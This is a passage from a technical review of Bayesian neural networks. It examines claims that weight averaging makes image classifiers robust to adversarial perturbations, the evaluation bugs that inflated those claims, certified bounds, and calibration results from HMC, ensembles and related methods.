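where the $a_i$ depend only on the training data. If the data lie on a flat surface through the origin and $v$ is perpendicular to it, every $v^\top x_i$ is zero, and so is the sum. This holds for a training set of any size. The similarity that corresponds to a wide neural network also depends on the length of the input, but that length has zero slope in a perpendicular direction too.

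A flat surface is a strong assumption. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately on curved surfaces, because a prediction often depends mainly on nearby training points, but they did not prove this. They also note that only the mean gradient vanishes, so individual networks can still have large gradients and be easy to attack.

They checked the result on a small regression problem whose inputs lie on a line in the plane. With 512 hidden units, the average slope away from the line was 0.013 for a network sampled by HMC and 0.123 for one trained in the ordinary way. With 16 units, the slopes were 0.056 and 0.434. Averaging made a large difference, but widening the ordinary network also reduced its slope considerably.

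### What a vanishing gradient implies about attacks

A zero gradient at a data point does not prove that the network is robust there. Suppose moving a distance $t$ off the surface changes the averaged logit to $4-1000t^2$. The gradient at $t=0$ is zero, so a single FGSM step has no direction to follow, but at $t=0.1$ the logit is −6 and the answer is wrong. Any search that tries points at that distance will find the mistake. PGD may also find it if it starts from a random point inside the bound, because the theorem does not cover gradients off the surface.

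Carbone and colleagues state their theorem for the gradient of the loss, which hides this problem. Cross-entropy loss can't fall below zero, so if a single network had a loss of exactly zero at a data point, its loss gradient there would be zero in every direction, without any averaging. The network could still be easy to fool a short distance away. Bortolussi and colleagues proved a more informative result for the output, because a single network's output can have a steep slope even where its loss is zero.

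In some cases averaging also protects against gradient-free attacks. In the example with $4x_1+c\,x_2$, the mean logit doesn't depend on $x_2$, so no attack can change the answer by moving that coordinate. A Gaussian process whose similarity depends only on inner products is protected in the same way. This protection isn't guaranteed for wide neural networks, because moving further off the surface changes the length of the input. Bortolussi and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only gradient-based attacks.

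The theorem also does not show that averaging protects against changes along the surface, because it assumes that the network classifies every point there correctly, which takes unlimited data. The mistakes that Gilmer and colleagues found lay on the sphere, close to correctly classified points. The fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described vary within the data and predict the label, so plausible networks should use them in similar ways, and averaging should not cancel their effects.

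Carbone and colleagues' experiments show that a failed gradient attack is hard to interpret. They compared two gradient attacks, FGSM and PGD, with an attack that moves each pixel up or down by 0.1 at random. On MNIST, an HMC network classified 96% of images correctly under FGSM and 97% under PGD, but only 85% under the random attack. For a variational network on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, the figures were 83%, 92% and 74%. Carbone and colleagues take this as evidence that the gradients had become useless to an attacker, as the theorem predicts. If so, these gradient attacks can't measure robustness. The random attack alone shows that the HMC network's robust accuracy was at most 85%, and a stronger attack might have lowered that bound further.

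In the later experiments, Bortolussi and colleagues compared ordinary, variational and HMC training on the same architecture, with a bound of 0.1 on MNIST and 0.05 on Fashion MNIST:

| Data and training | Accuracy without attack | Share of images on which PGD failed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.4% | 33.4% |
| MNIST, variational | 97.4% | 50.8% |
| MNIST, HMC | 91.4% | 86.4% |
| Fashion MNIST, ordinary | 89.1% | 41.0% |
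| Fashion MNIST, variational | 86.2% | 58.1% |
| Fashion MNIST, HMC | 82.8% | 63.9% |

On both datasets, the method closest to the true posterior resisted PGD best, as the optimistic view predicts, but it was also the least accurate on unaltered images. In a wider comparison of more than 1,000 networks, the more accurate HMC networks were also more robust to FGSM, while ordinary networks showed the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Variational networks behaved more like ordinary ones, possibly because variational inference often underestimates uncertainty.

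Bortolussi and colleagues also tried ZOO, an attack that uses only the network's outputs, and again found the Bayesian networks harder to fool. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because ZOO estimates the gradient by comparing outputs at nearby inputs. If the true gradient is close to zero, the estimate will be too. An attack that compared inputs further apart would better test what the theorem leaves open.

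### Uncertainty as a warning

Averaging might reveal that something is wrong with an input even if it doesn't prevent a wrong answer. Rawat and colleagues tested this in 2017 with four approximate Bayesian methods, including variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout. They trained each on MNIST and attacked it with FGSM, using the gradient of a prediction averaged over 100 sampled networks.

All four lost accuracy quickly as the attack grew stronger, so Rawat and colleagues concluded that Bayesian networks are vulnerable. But the networks' uncertainty also rose, whether measured by the total entropy, the mutual information or the share of sampled networks that disagreed with the majority. It rose too when they attacked the Bayesian networks with images made to fool an ordinary one. Random noise had a similar effect, which suggested to them that Bayesian networks treat adversarial images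 as lying away from the training data. They proposed using this uncertainty to detect attacks.

Uncertainty was not a reliable warning for every unfamiliar input. One of the four methods, probabilistic backpropagation, gave uncertain predictions after very small adversarial changes but highly confident predictions on some kinds of meaningless noise.

Smith and Gal took up the same idea in a 2018 paper on measures of uncertainty for detecting adversarial examples. In another paper that year, on idealised models, they used the same set-up to test dropout networks on photographs of cats and dogs, flagging an image as adversarial when the mutual information was high. They scored the detector by how often it ranked an attacked image above an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5. A single dropout network scored 0.63, and an average of five scored 0.77. Uncertainty therefore helped somewhat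 in detecting attacks, but a detector at this level would miss many altered images or raise many false alarms.

Rawat and colleagues used an attack aimed only at changing the predicted label. They did not test an attacker who knows that a detector monitors the network's uncertainty and so tries to change the label while keeping the uncertainty low.

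## The case that averaging over weights does not stop adversarial examples

To fool a Bayesian network, an attacker has to change the averaged prediction, which is hard only if plausible networks have different weaknesses.

### When the average moves with its members

A linear classifier shows when averaging helps and when it doesn't. The one in the earlier example had 10,000 inputs and weights of 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker who changed every input by $\varepsilon=0.1$ could move its logit by 10. Now give each weight an independent Gaussian posterior with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. (The figures for this classifier are worked arithmetic, not experimental results.) The attacker pushes each input in the direction that opposes $\mu_i$. In a network drawn from the posterior, the logit then falls by a random amount with

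$$\text{mean}=\varepsilon\sum_i|\mu_i|,\qquad \text{standard deviation}=\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$$

Suppose the means are still 0.01 in size and the standard deviations are also 0.01. This is a lot of uncertainty, since about one weight in six has the opposite sign in any sampled network. Yet the logit falls by 10 on average, with a spread of only 0.1 between networks. The weights vary independently, so their deviations mostly cancel, while the attacker's small gains add up.

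If the logit starts at 5 and the inputs are about 1 in size, MacKay's formula gives an averaged probability of 0.986 before the attack and 0.014 after it. With a single network that uses the mean weights, the probability would fall from 0.993 to 0.007. Averaging makes the wrong answer slightly less confident but doesn't prevent it. Even an attacker who knows only one sampled network can succeed, because 84% of its weights have the same sign as the mean weights. An attack tuned to that network lowers the average logit from 5 to −1.8.

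If the means are instead zero, an attack tuned to any one sampled network moves that network's logit by about 8 but does not change the average logit. However, the average logit is zero for every input, so the classifier always outputs a probability of 0.5. The classifier can distinguish between inputs only if the data determine the signs of some weights, and an attacker can exploit those weights.

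In an intermediate case, suppose 2,500 weights have means of size 0.01 and the other 7,500 have means of zero. An attack can move the logit of a typical sampled network by about 9 but the average logit by only 2.5. If the logit starts at 5, the attack can flip the sampled network's answer but not the average's. But a single network with the mean weights has the same logits as the average, so it is equally robust. For a Gaussian posterior, the mean is also the peak, which ordinary training with weight decay can find. Deep networks are not linear in their weights, so averaging might help them more, but only experiments can show how much.

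Averaging therefore helps only where the data leave a weight's sign undetermined. The faint features that Ilyas and colleagues found predict the label, so the data probably determine the signs of their weights. In a training set of 50,000 images, the sampling error of a correlation is about 0.0045, so a feature whose correlation with the label is only 0.02 is more than four standard errors from zero. Plausible networks should agree on the sign of that feature's weight. Overlapping features complicate this, because the data may determine the sum of two weights but not each one separately. An attacker can still move both inputs in the same direction by the same amount, though, and the effect of that depends only on the sum.

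### Early negative results

Some evidence against the robustness of Bayesian networks appeared before the best-known claims for it. According to Feng and colleagues, Feinman and others proposed in 2017 to detect adversarial examples using the uncertainty of dropout networks, and Carlini and Wagner broke this method the same year, along with most other detectors of the time. Feng and colleagues credit a 2021 thesis by Arno Blaas with the first negative evidence on the accuracy of Bayesian networks under attack. Blaas compared a network sampled by HMC with an ordinary one on MNIST and Fashion MNIST and found no difference in robustness.

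Another warning came from Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2021), who had helped to develop the theory of cancelling gradients. In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*, they reasoned that an attacker should stop using the average gradient if it carries no information. They instead used a genetic algorithm, which starts from random changes to the image within the bound, keeps those that raise the loss most, combines them and repeats. They tested it on five approximate inference methods, with bounds of 0.1 on MNIST and 0.05 on Fashion MNIST.

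PGD had almost no success against HMC networks on MNIST, but the genetic algorithm fooled the network on up to 40% of the images that had survived PGD. Yuan and colleagues also trained an ordinary network to imitate the Bayesian one and altered images using only the imitation. These images fooled the HMC network considerably more often than PGD did, so the ordinary network's gradient was more useful for finding adversarial examples than the Bayesian network's own averaged gradient.

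Yuan and colleagues still found the HMC networks considerably more robust than ordinary ones usually are. But when an attack with less information beats one with more, the better-informed one has probably failed for a technical reason. Yuan and colleagues' PGD attack also took only five steps.

### Errors in the tests of Bayesian networks

Feng and colleagues looked for such reasons in the code behind four papers. To their knowledge, these were the only papers that claimed robustness for Bayesian networks, had public code and had not already been refuted. Three errors account for most of what they found in the accuracy tests.

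All four implementations applied the softmax function twice. An ordinary network outputs logits, so standard attack software applies a softmax before computing the loss. A Bayesian network has to average probabilities, so its output has already been through a softmax when the software applies another. With ten classes, if the network is certain of one class, the second softmax turns that class's probability from 1 into 0.23 and each of the others from 0 into 0.09. The attacker's loss then differs little between a network that is certain and right and one that is certain and wrong. With exact arithmetic and two classes, an attack on the averaged prediction would still point in the correct direction, but its gradients would be smaller and more vulnerable to rounding.

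The tests by Carbone and colleagues and by Bortolussi and colleagues also averaged the gradients of the individual networks' losses, when they should have taken the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. Let $p_m$ be the probability that network $m$ gives the true label, $\ell_m=-\log p_m$ its loss, and $\bar p$ the average of the $p_m$. Because $\nabla p_m=-p_m\nabla\ell_m$, the chain rule gives

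$$\nabla(-\log\bar p)=-\frac{1}{\bar p}\,\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\nabla p_m=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{p_m}{\bar p}\,\nabla\ell_m$$

The average gradient leaves out the factor $p_m/\bar p$. When the attack has already fooled a network, its $p_m$ is near zero, so it contributes almost nothing to the correct gradient, which comes mostly from the networks not yet fooled. Without that factor, the networks already fooled dominate the sum, because cross-entropy is steep where a network is wrong and nearly flat where it is confidently right.

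An attack that follows the gradient of the average loss can even help the classifier. Suppose there are two classes and two networks, and the first network gives the true label a probability of 0.9 while the second gives it 0.1. Brightening a pixel raises the true label's logit at a rate of 3 in the first network and lowers it at a rate of 1 in the second. The average of the two losses then rises at a rate of 0.3, so the attacker brightens the pixel. But the average probability of the true label also rises, at a rate of 0.09, so the attacker should have darkened the pixel instead.

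When all the networks give the same probability, every factor $p_m/\bar p$ is 1 and the two gradients are equal. This happens in the theorem on cancelling gradients, where all the networks fit the data perfectly. Feng and colleagues accept the theorem but say it doesn't seem to explain the robustness measured on real networks.

The remaining error was numerical. The networks in these tests produced very large logits, which caused overflow and left many samples with a gradient of zero. In single-precision arithmetic, a probability rounds to exactly 1 once its logit leads the others by only about 17. The computed gradient of the loss is then zero, so FGSM and PGD leave the image unchanged.

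### The corrected results

To repair the attack, Feng and colleagues removed the extra softmax, used the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss and divided the logits by 100 while searching for altered images. They then tested those images on the unmodified networks. The division is legitimate, because robust accuracy counts every allowed change that fools the network, however the attacker found it. These are the results for MNIST:

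| Network | No attack | FGSM, reported | FGSM, corrected | PGD, reported | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 95.89% | 96.0% | 11.62% | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational | 97.35% | 93.6% | 51.45% | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The reported HMC figures are slightly above the accuracy Feng and colleagues measured with no attack, which suggests that the original attacks had hardly any effect. With the corrections, 40 steps of PGD broke both networks almost completely.

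The corrected figures are for a bound of 0.3, which is common for MNIST but much larger than the 0.1 that Bortolussi and colleagues used in their later tests. Their formula for the attack in those tests also averages the gradients, so the 86.4% robustness they reported for HMC is unreliable. The true figure at 0.1 may still be well above 2%, since the smaller bound further limits how much an attacker can change the image.

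Zhang and others (2021) proposed a training penalty to make Bayesian networks more robust. Feng and colleagues found that the paper's PGD attack used the gradient of one randomly chosen network and a step size thousands of times larger than the bound, so each step moved most pixels to one edge of the allowed range. In this case, the network misclassified most images even under the faulty attack, with accuracy of 11.4% at a bound of 0.16 and 3.6% at 0.3. When Feng and colleagues corrected the attack, accuracy fell to 4.2% and 0.04%, respectively.

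Smith and Gal's 2018 work on detecting attacks with a dropout network contained errors of a different kind. The code left batch normalisation in training mode, so the network rescaled its signals using statistics from the whole batch. Unaltered, noisy and adversarial images went through in separate batches, so these statistics could reveal each image's type.

The code also clipped the noisy images to values between 0 and 1, although their pixels ran from 0 to 255. This erased most of the images' content and made them look nearly alike, so the network had little uncertainty about them and accepted them. After Feng and colleagues fixed these errors, the detector did no better than chance, and epistemic uncertainty worked no better than total uncertainty. The same errors may have inflated the detection scores in Gal and Smith's paper on idealised models, which used the same set-up, but Feng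 and colleagues did not re-examine that paper.

### New tests of four Bayesian methods

Fixing the old code showed that the evidence for robustness was faulty. Feng and colleagues also trained their own Bayesian networks to find out how robust well-trained ones are. They used HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference with an independent Gaussian for each weight, and function-space variational inference, a newer method that works with the distribution over the network's outputs. The attacker knew the whole network and could sample from its posterior. The PGD attack used 10 samples in each of its 40 steps, and the final predictions averaged over 100 samples.

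The table shows accuracy under PGD, with perturbation bounds of 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on Fashion MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The networks were small convolutional networks for MNIST and Fashion MNIST, and ResNet-18s for CIFAR-10.

| Training | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.57% | 6.73% | not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.52% | 5.37% | 4.23% |
| Variational, weights | 0.64% | 5.50% | 5.25% |
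| Variational, function space | 0.60% | 5.45% | 5.18% |
| Ordinary | 1.10% | 8.02% | 4.74% |

Without an attack, all these networks scored about 99% on MNIST, 92% to 93% on Fashion MNIST and 93% to 95% on CIFAR-10. Under attack, they all did worse than random guessing among ten classes. The ordinary network was slightly ahead on two datasets, though Feng and colleagues see no significant difference.

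On CIFAR-10, the function-space network kept an accuracy of 43.9% under FGSM, a one-step attack, compared with 24.0% for the ordinary network. PGD reduced both to about 5%, so a researcher who tested only with FGSM could have reported a large Bayesian advantage.

Bounds this large may break every network trained without a defence, which would hide a modest advantage. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues withstood a bound of 0.3 on most MNIST images, but smaller bounds are more informative for comparing undefended networks. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison over a range of smaller bounds, with different priors, learning rates and training times. Robust accuracy depended heavily on these choices and on the random seed, and Bayesian networks were not markedly more robust. This casts doubt on the gap between HMC and ordinary training that Bortolussi and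 colleagues reported at a bound of 0.1, although the two studies used different networks.

The HMC result is harder to interpret. Feng and colleagues trained a network with only about 100,000 parameters on 10,000 MNIST images. They discarded the first 100 HMC samples and kept the next 100. Each sample took only 20 steps, far fewer than Izmailov and colleagues used. The paper gives two figures for the network's accuracy on ordinary MNIST images, 99.26% in the results and about 96% in the description of the training. Feng and colleagues leave open whether larger networks sampled by HMC are also vulnerable.

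### Attacks on the uncertainty itself

Feng and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty can be used to detect attacked images. They mixed equal numbers of unaltered and attacked images and discarded those with the highest total uncertainty. They varied the share discarded from 0% to 99% and averaged the accuracy on the images that remained. A detector that discards at random scores 50. They put a perfect detector at 87.5 and a completely fooled one, which discards the unaltered images first, at 12.5. The exact limits are about 85 and 15, because accuracy is a ratio that follows a curve as images are discarded, while their figures assume a straight line.

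For this test they built an attack that they call PGD+. Its first 40 steps change the answer, and another 40 reduce the uncertainty while keeping the image within the original bound. It produced these scores:

| Training | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 60.2 | 41.3 | not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 27.3 | 28.9 | 19.7 |
| Variational, weights | 20.3 | 24.9 | 19.9 |
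| Variational, function space | 17.5 | 24.2 | 20.1 |

In most cases the warning was worse than useless, since the networks were more certain about attacked images than about real ones. The exception was HMC on MNIST, whose score of 60 was well short of a perfect detector's but better than chance and far better than the other methods' scores. HMC also did best on Fashion MNIST, but scored below chance. Its wrong answers were less confident too. Under PGD+ on MNIST, the average cross-entropy on the accepted images was 4.5 for HMC and more than 10 for each of the others. Better inference therefore seems to make the uncertainty harder to manipulate, even though it did not stop the attacks from causing wrong answers.

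Plain PGD, which ignores uncertainty, was almost as effective as PGD+ in several cases. It maximises the loss, which pushes the averaged probability of the true label towards zero. With two classes, a probability near zero means the average is nearly certain of the wrong label, so its total entropy, and therefore the mutual information, is close to zero. An attack that succeeds this well must have fooled nearly all the sampled networks in the same way, as in the linear example with well-determined weights.

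FGSM did not push uncertainty below the level for unaltered images. This fits the early results of Rawat and colleagues, who attacked only with FGSM and found that uncertainty rose. Their finding may hold for FGSM, but it doesn't carry over to a 40-step attack. Feng and colleagues also cite a 2022 proof by Florian Tramèr that a strong enough detector could be turned into a robust classifier, although this would take a great deal of computation. Claims to detect attacks reliably therefore deserve as much scepticism as claims to resist them.

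Bayesian networks are popular for recognising unfamiliar kinds of input, such as a photograph of a shirt given to a network that reads digits. Feng and colleagues attacked this use too, by mixing familiar and unfamiliar images and altering only the unfamiliar ones, solely to reduce the network's uncertainty. On MNIST, the function-space method scored 84.1 before the attack, which is close to perfect, and 15.5 after it, because the network rejected nearly all the real digits before it rejected the clothes. HMC fell from 83.9 to 47.2. According to Feng and colleagues, nobody had demonstrated this failure in Bayesian networks before.

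They recommend several checks for future tests. One is to keep increasing the bound, because an attacker free to change the image completely should be able to fool any classifier. If accuracy stays high then, the attack isn't working. Another is to monitor for vanishing gradients. A third is to attack an ordinary network whose weights come from the posterior.

Later work has largely accepted the criticism. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, cite the attacks by Feng and colleagues as evidence that Bayesian methods do not guarantee robustness, and look for explicit defences instead.

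### Adversarial training for Bayesian networks

In 2018, Liu and others combined adversarial training with variational inference in a method called Adv-BNN, expecting random weights to strengthen the defence. Feng and colleagues report that its robustness fell significantly when Roland Zimmermann re-evaluated it in 2019 with an attack that averaged gradients over the random weights. They add that any remaining robustness might come entirely from the adversarial training. Showing that the Bayesian part helps would require comparing Adv-BNN with an ordinary adversarially trained network under an equally strong attack.

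According to Feng and colleagues, Doan and others (2022) observed that direct adversarial training can make the posterior collapse, leaving the sampled networks nearly identical. Feng and colleagues also found the double softmax and the averaged gradients in the code for a 2021 paper by Wicker and others on certifiable Bayesian training. They estimate that the paper's reported robust accuracy of 40% for HMC on Fashion MNIST at a bound of 0.1 should be about 6%.

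Their more basic objection is that adversarial training replaces the observed images in the likelihood with altered ones that change whenever the weights change. The resulting distribution over networks may be useful, but it no longer approximates the posterior of the original model.

Arce and colleagues answer this objection by putting the attacker into the model. They describe the attack as a random channel that turns a clean input $x$ into a corrupted one $x'$ with probability $p(x'\mid x,w)$, and assume during training that the label depends on the corrupted input. The posterior for the classifier's weights is then

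$$p(w\mid\mathcal D)\;\propto\;p(w)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb E_{x_i'\mid x_i,w}\bigl[p(y_i\mid x_i',w)\bigr]$$

If the channel always produces the worst change and the user keeps only one setting of the weights, the method reduces to ordinary adversarial training. A broader channel lets the user express uncertainty about which attack to expect. Arce and colleagues report that training against a distribution of attacks can protect against kinds of attack not used in training. They also criticise an earlier method, Bayesian Adversarial Learning, by proving that no single joint distribution is consistent with all the steps of its sampling procedure.

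Their other defence changes prediction rather than training. It infers which clean inputs could have produced the corrupted one and averages the network's predictions for them. The earlier classifier with two measurements shows why uncertainty about the attacker can help. Its weights were exactly right, but it classified only 21% of inputs correctly when an attacker could shift each measurement by up to 0.12.

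If the defender assumes that an attacker has shifted every measurement by exactly 0.12 against its class, Bayes' rule gives a classifier that gets 91% of attacked inputs right but almost every ordinary input wrong. If the defender instead assumes that each measurement has moved by an unknown amount between −0.12 and 0.12, with all amounts equally likely, the classifier gets nearly all ordinary inputs right and 66% of inputs right under the worst attack. These percentages also come from worked arithmetic. The weights are known exactly in this example, so the whole improvement comes from uncertainty about the input.

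This second defence is hard to carry out for photographs. A simple version compares the received image with every training image, so the system must store them all. It also requires the probability that the attack would turn one image into another, which has no formula for attacks such as PGD. For these reasons, Arce and colleagues consider protection during training more practical.

### Defences that add noise

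Randomness can also enter through the input or the signals inside the network. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote, which provably stays the same for small enough changes to the input. Arce and colleagues derive this method as a special case of their framework, with simple noise as the channel. Randomised smoothing averages over inputs and the Bayesian model average over weights, so the guarantees for smoothing don't support the claim that weight uncertainty makes networks robust.

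Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, tested whether the directions in which noise varies affect robustness. They measured how attacks changed the signals in one layer of a small network, added noise that varied most in the same directions, and retrained the later layers. On Fashion MNIST, the network then classified 54% of images correctly under attacks bounded at 0.10 from AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. With noise of the same total strength spread evenly in all directions, it classified 26% correctly.

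These figures may overstate the benefit. The advantage of shaped noise was much smaller against Square, an attack that does not use gradients, and appeared only at the largest bounds. Part of the gain may come from making gradients less informative, much as in the early tests of Bayesian networks. Stronger noise also lowered accuracy on ordinary images. Preble and colleagues found that adding Gaussian noise to the input worked about as well against weak and moderate attacks.

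### Certified bounds

A failed attack can always mean a weak attacker. A certificate avoids this problem by proving that no change within the bound can alter the answer. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, calculate two kinds of guarantee for a set $T$ of allowed inputs. The first bounds the posterior probability of drawing a network that is safe on all of them,

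$$P_{\text{safe}}=P_{w\sim p(w\mid\mathcal D)}\bigl(f^{w}(x)\in S\ \text{ for all } x\in T\bigr)$$

where $S$ is the set of acceptable outputs. The other concerns the averaged prediction, which is what a user acts on. An average can be safe even if many of its members are not.

Their method uses arithmetic on ranges. If a weight lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and an input between 0.9 and 1.1, their product must lie between 0.72 and 1.32. The method divides the plausible weights into boxes and carries these ranges through the network to get lower and upper bounds on the outputs for all weights in a box and all allowed inputs. It then counts each box's result in proportion to the box's posterior probability. The bounds hold for any method of attack, but the ranges widen with every layer, so larger networks get looser guarantees.

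The largest network that Wicker and colleagues tested had 471,000 parameters and distinguished two classes of traffic sign. They trained it adversarially and could then certify some of its answers for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, a quarter of the usual bound on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, they used a network with one hidden layer of 128 units and a loss designed to promote robustness. Its answers were on average certifiably correct up to a bound of 0.075, a quarter of the 0.3 that Feng and colleagues used. Wicker and colleagues describe this as on a par with results for ordinary networks. The result therefore shows that a Bayesian network can be made provably robust to small changes, but it doesn't show that being Bayesian helps.

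They also certified uncertainty. When they gave the MNIST network pictures of clothes, they proved that no change of up to 0.06 per pixel could raise its confidence in any digit above 0.4. At 0.10 they could not guarantee anything. This offers some protection against the attack on unfamiliar inputs, but only for much smaller changes than Feng and colleagues allowed.

The most practical test involved 40 small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Wicker and colleagues divided the possible encounters into 1.8 million regions and certified 74% of them as safe, meaning that networks with more than 98% of the posterior probability gave the right advice throughout the region. They certified another 21% as unsafe. The system's ordinary accuracy was 92%, so about 18% of its decisions were correct but not certifiably robust.

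On the same task they compared HMC with variational inference and proved higher lower bounds for HMC. This is better evidence for accurate inference than a failed gradient attack, since a vanishing gradient can't produce such a bound. But the networks had a single hidden layer of 125 units, the two methods used different priors, and the comparison did not include an ordinary network.

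## Whether Bayesian inference improves calibration in practice

Exact Bayesian averaging is calibrated when the model is correct. Experiments are needed to show how much of this guarantee holds when the model is a neural network with a prior chosen for convenience.

### The calibration guarantee

Suppose the true weights $w$ come from the prior, and the training data $\mathcal D$ and the label $y$ of a new input $x$ come from the likelihood under those weights. Write $q(\mathcal D)=p(y=1\mid x,\mathcal D)$ for the Bayesian model average. Imagine repeating the whole process many times, with new true weights and new data each time, and look at the cases in which the average comes out at $p$. The share of them with label 1 is

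$$P\bigl(y=1\mid q(\mathcal D)=p\bigr)=\mathbb E\bigl[P(y=1\mid x,\mathcal D)\mid q(\mathcal D)=p\bigr]=\mathbb E\bigl[q(\mathcal D)\mid q(\mathcal D)=p\bigr]=p$$

The first step averages over all the training sets that lead to the forecast $p$. The second replaces the true probability of label 1 given the data with the model's probability. These probabilities are equal because the data came from the model's prior and likelihood.

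If a mint makes coins whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and one coin lands heads three times in a row, the maximum likelihood estimate of that coin's chance of heads is 1. The Bayesian forecast of heads on the next toss is 0.8, and 80% of the coins from this mint that start with three heads land heads on the fourth toss.

With a correct prior, Bayesian predictions are guaranteed to be calibrated only on average over the rules that could have generated the data. For example, a fair coin lands heads half the time, even if the forecast gives heads a different probability. Someone who trains a classifier has one dataset, produced by one true rule, so even a correct prior doesn't ensure a low expected calibration error (ECE) on that task.

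Bayesian inference doesn't guarantee calibration if the model is wrong. If the mint makes only fair coins, the forecast of 0.8 after three heads comes true half the time, so it is overconfident. If the mint makes only two-headed coins, the same forecast always comes true, so it is underconfident. More tosses would correct the error from the prior in both cases, but more data can't correct a wrong likelihood. In the earlier example from Błasiok and colleagues, no logistic curve matched the true probabilities. With unlimited data, the posterior concentrates on the best-fitting curve, which still gives 0.81 where the true probability is 0.5.

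### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on modern networks

Nobody believes that Gaussian random weights produced the labels on photographs, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to image classifiers. The HMC experiment by Izmailov and colleagues is the best test of whether something like it still holds. They used a 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a network that reads words in order for IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. On CIFAR-10, each HMC sample took 70,248 steps and about an hour. They kept 720 samples from three chains, which took as much computation as 60 million passes through the training data. Their ordinary network took 500 passes, and their ensemble of 50 networks took 25,000.

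They changed the usual training procedure to give the posterior a clear meaning. They replaced batch normalisation because it makes the output for one image depend on the other images in the batch. They also left out data augmentation, the practice of randomly shifting and flipping the training images.

The table gives accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set and on versions of it with noise, blur and other corruptions. SGLD is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a sampler that needs less computation. It adds noise to ordinary training steps and saves the networks produced along the way.

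| Method | Ordinary images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary network | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% |

HMC had the best accuracy and log-likelihood on ordinary test data for all three datasets. A shorter run on IMDB, with 80 samples, reached an accuracy of 86.6%, a log-likelihood of −0.311 per review and an ECE of 2.9%.

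The ordinary network had the worst ECE on every dataset. The other methods, including HMC, had similar ECEs, though variational inference did especially well on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network was very overconfident, while HMC was underconfident. Deep ensembles and variational inference were the best calibrated.

*Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) gives figures for three HMC chains on the same architecture:

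| Dataset | Accuracy | Test loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.7% | 0.307 | 5.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.4% | 1.205 | 13.1% |

If HMC is underconfident at every confidence level on CIFAR-10, an ECE of 5.9% means that its average confidence is about 85% while its accuracy is 91%. Its ECE on CIFAR-100 isn't far below the 16.5% that Guo and colleagues measured for an ordinary 110-layer ResNet, and is far above the 1.3% they reached with temperature scaling. The networks and training sets differ, so the comparison is rough. But even the most faithful Bayesian inference anyone had managed on such networks did not produce the calibrated probabilities that the guarantee would lead one to expect if the model were right.

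The benefit still depends on averaging the networks' predictions. Izmailov and colleagues plotted the probability that successive HMC samples, each a separate network, gave to the true label of an image. For some images, this probability swung between nearly 1 and nearly 0. Each of those networks is overconfident, but if 85% of them favour one label and 15% another, the average probability for the first label is about 0.85. The individual samples were also less accurate than an ordinarily trained network, so the whole advantage came from combining them.

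It is not entirely clear from the experiment how much a practitioner would gain, because the baselines did not include temperature scaling. The lack of data augmentation also weakened every method. When Izmailov and colleagues ran a sampler that needed far less computation, with augmentation, batch normalisation and a cold posterior (one sharper than Bayes' rule gives), it reached 91.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly higher than HMC.

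Uncertainty estimates also help to recognise images that belong to none of the known classes. On a score where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, HMC trained on CIFAR-10 scored 0.857 at spotting CIFAR-100 images and 0.881 at spotting house numbers. The ensemble scored 0.853 on both. HMC gave the best approximation to the posterior, but here too it did not beat a simpler specialised method, which uses Mahalanobis distance and scored 0.882 and 0.991.

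### Calibration as the data change

Covariate shift can make a fitted temperature wrong, so users also need to know how well calibration holds up when the inputs change. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues compared the main methods on images, text, advertising data and genetic sequences. For images, they trained on clean CIFAR-10 or ImageNet and tested on 80 corrupted versions of the test set, made with 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities.

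The table shows the median and upper-quartile ECE across the corrupted test sets. The ensemble had ten members.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Deep ensemble | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |
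| Variational | 6.4% | 18.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Variational, last layer only | 13.5% | 27.5% | 10.6% | 14.8% |

Every method got worse as the corruption grew. Temperature scaling was still better than no correction, but by much less, and the ensemble was clearly better on badly corrupted images.

The earlier example with equal margins shows why a fixed temperature fails. A temperature of 2.72 made the confidence match the accuracy there, but suppose blur lowers the accuracy from 95% to 70% and the margins from 8 to 5. The same temperature now gives a scaled margin of 1.84 and a confidence of 0.86. Matching the accuracy would take a temperature of 5.9, and finding that temperature requires labelled blurred images. An ensemble can lower its confidence on blurred images without labels if its members start to disagree about them.

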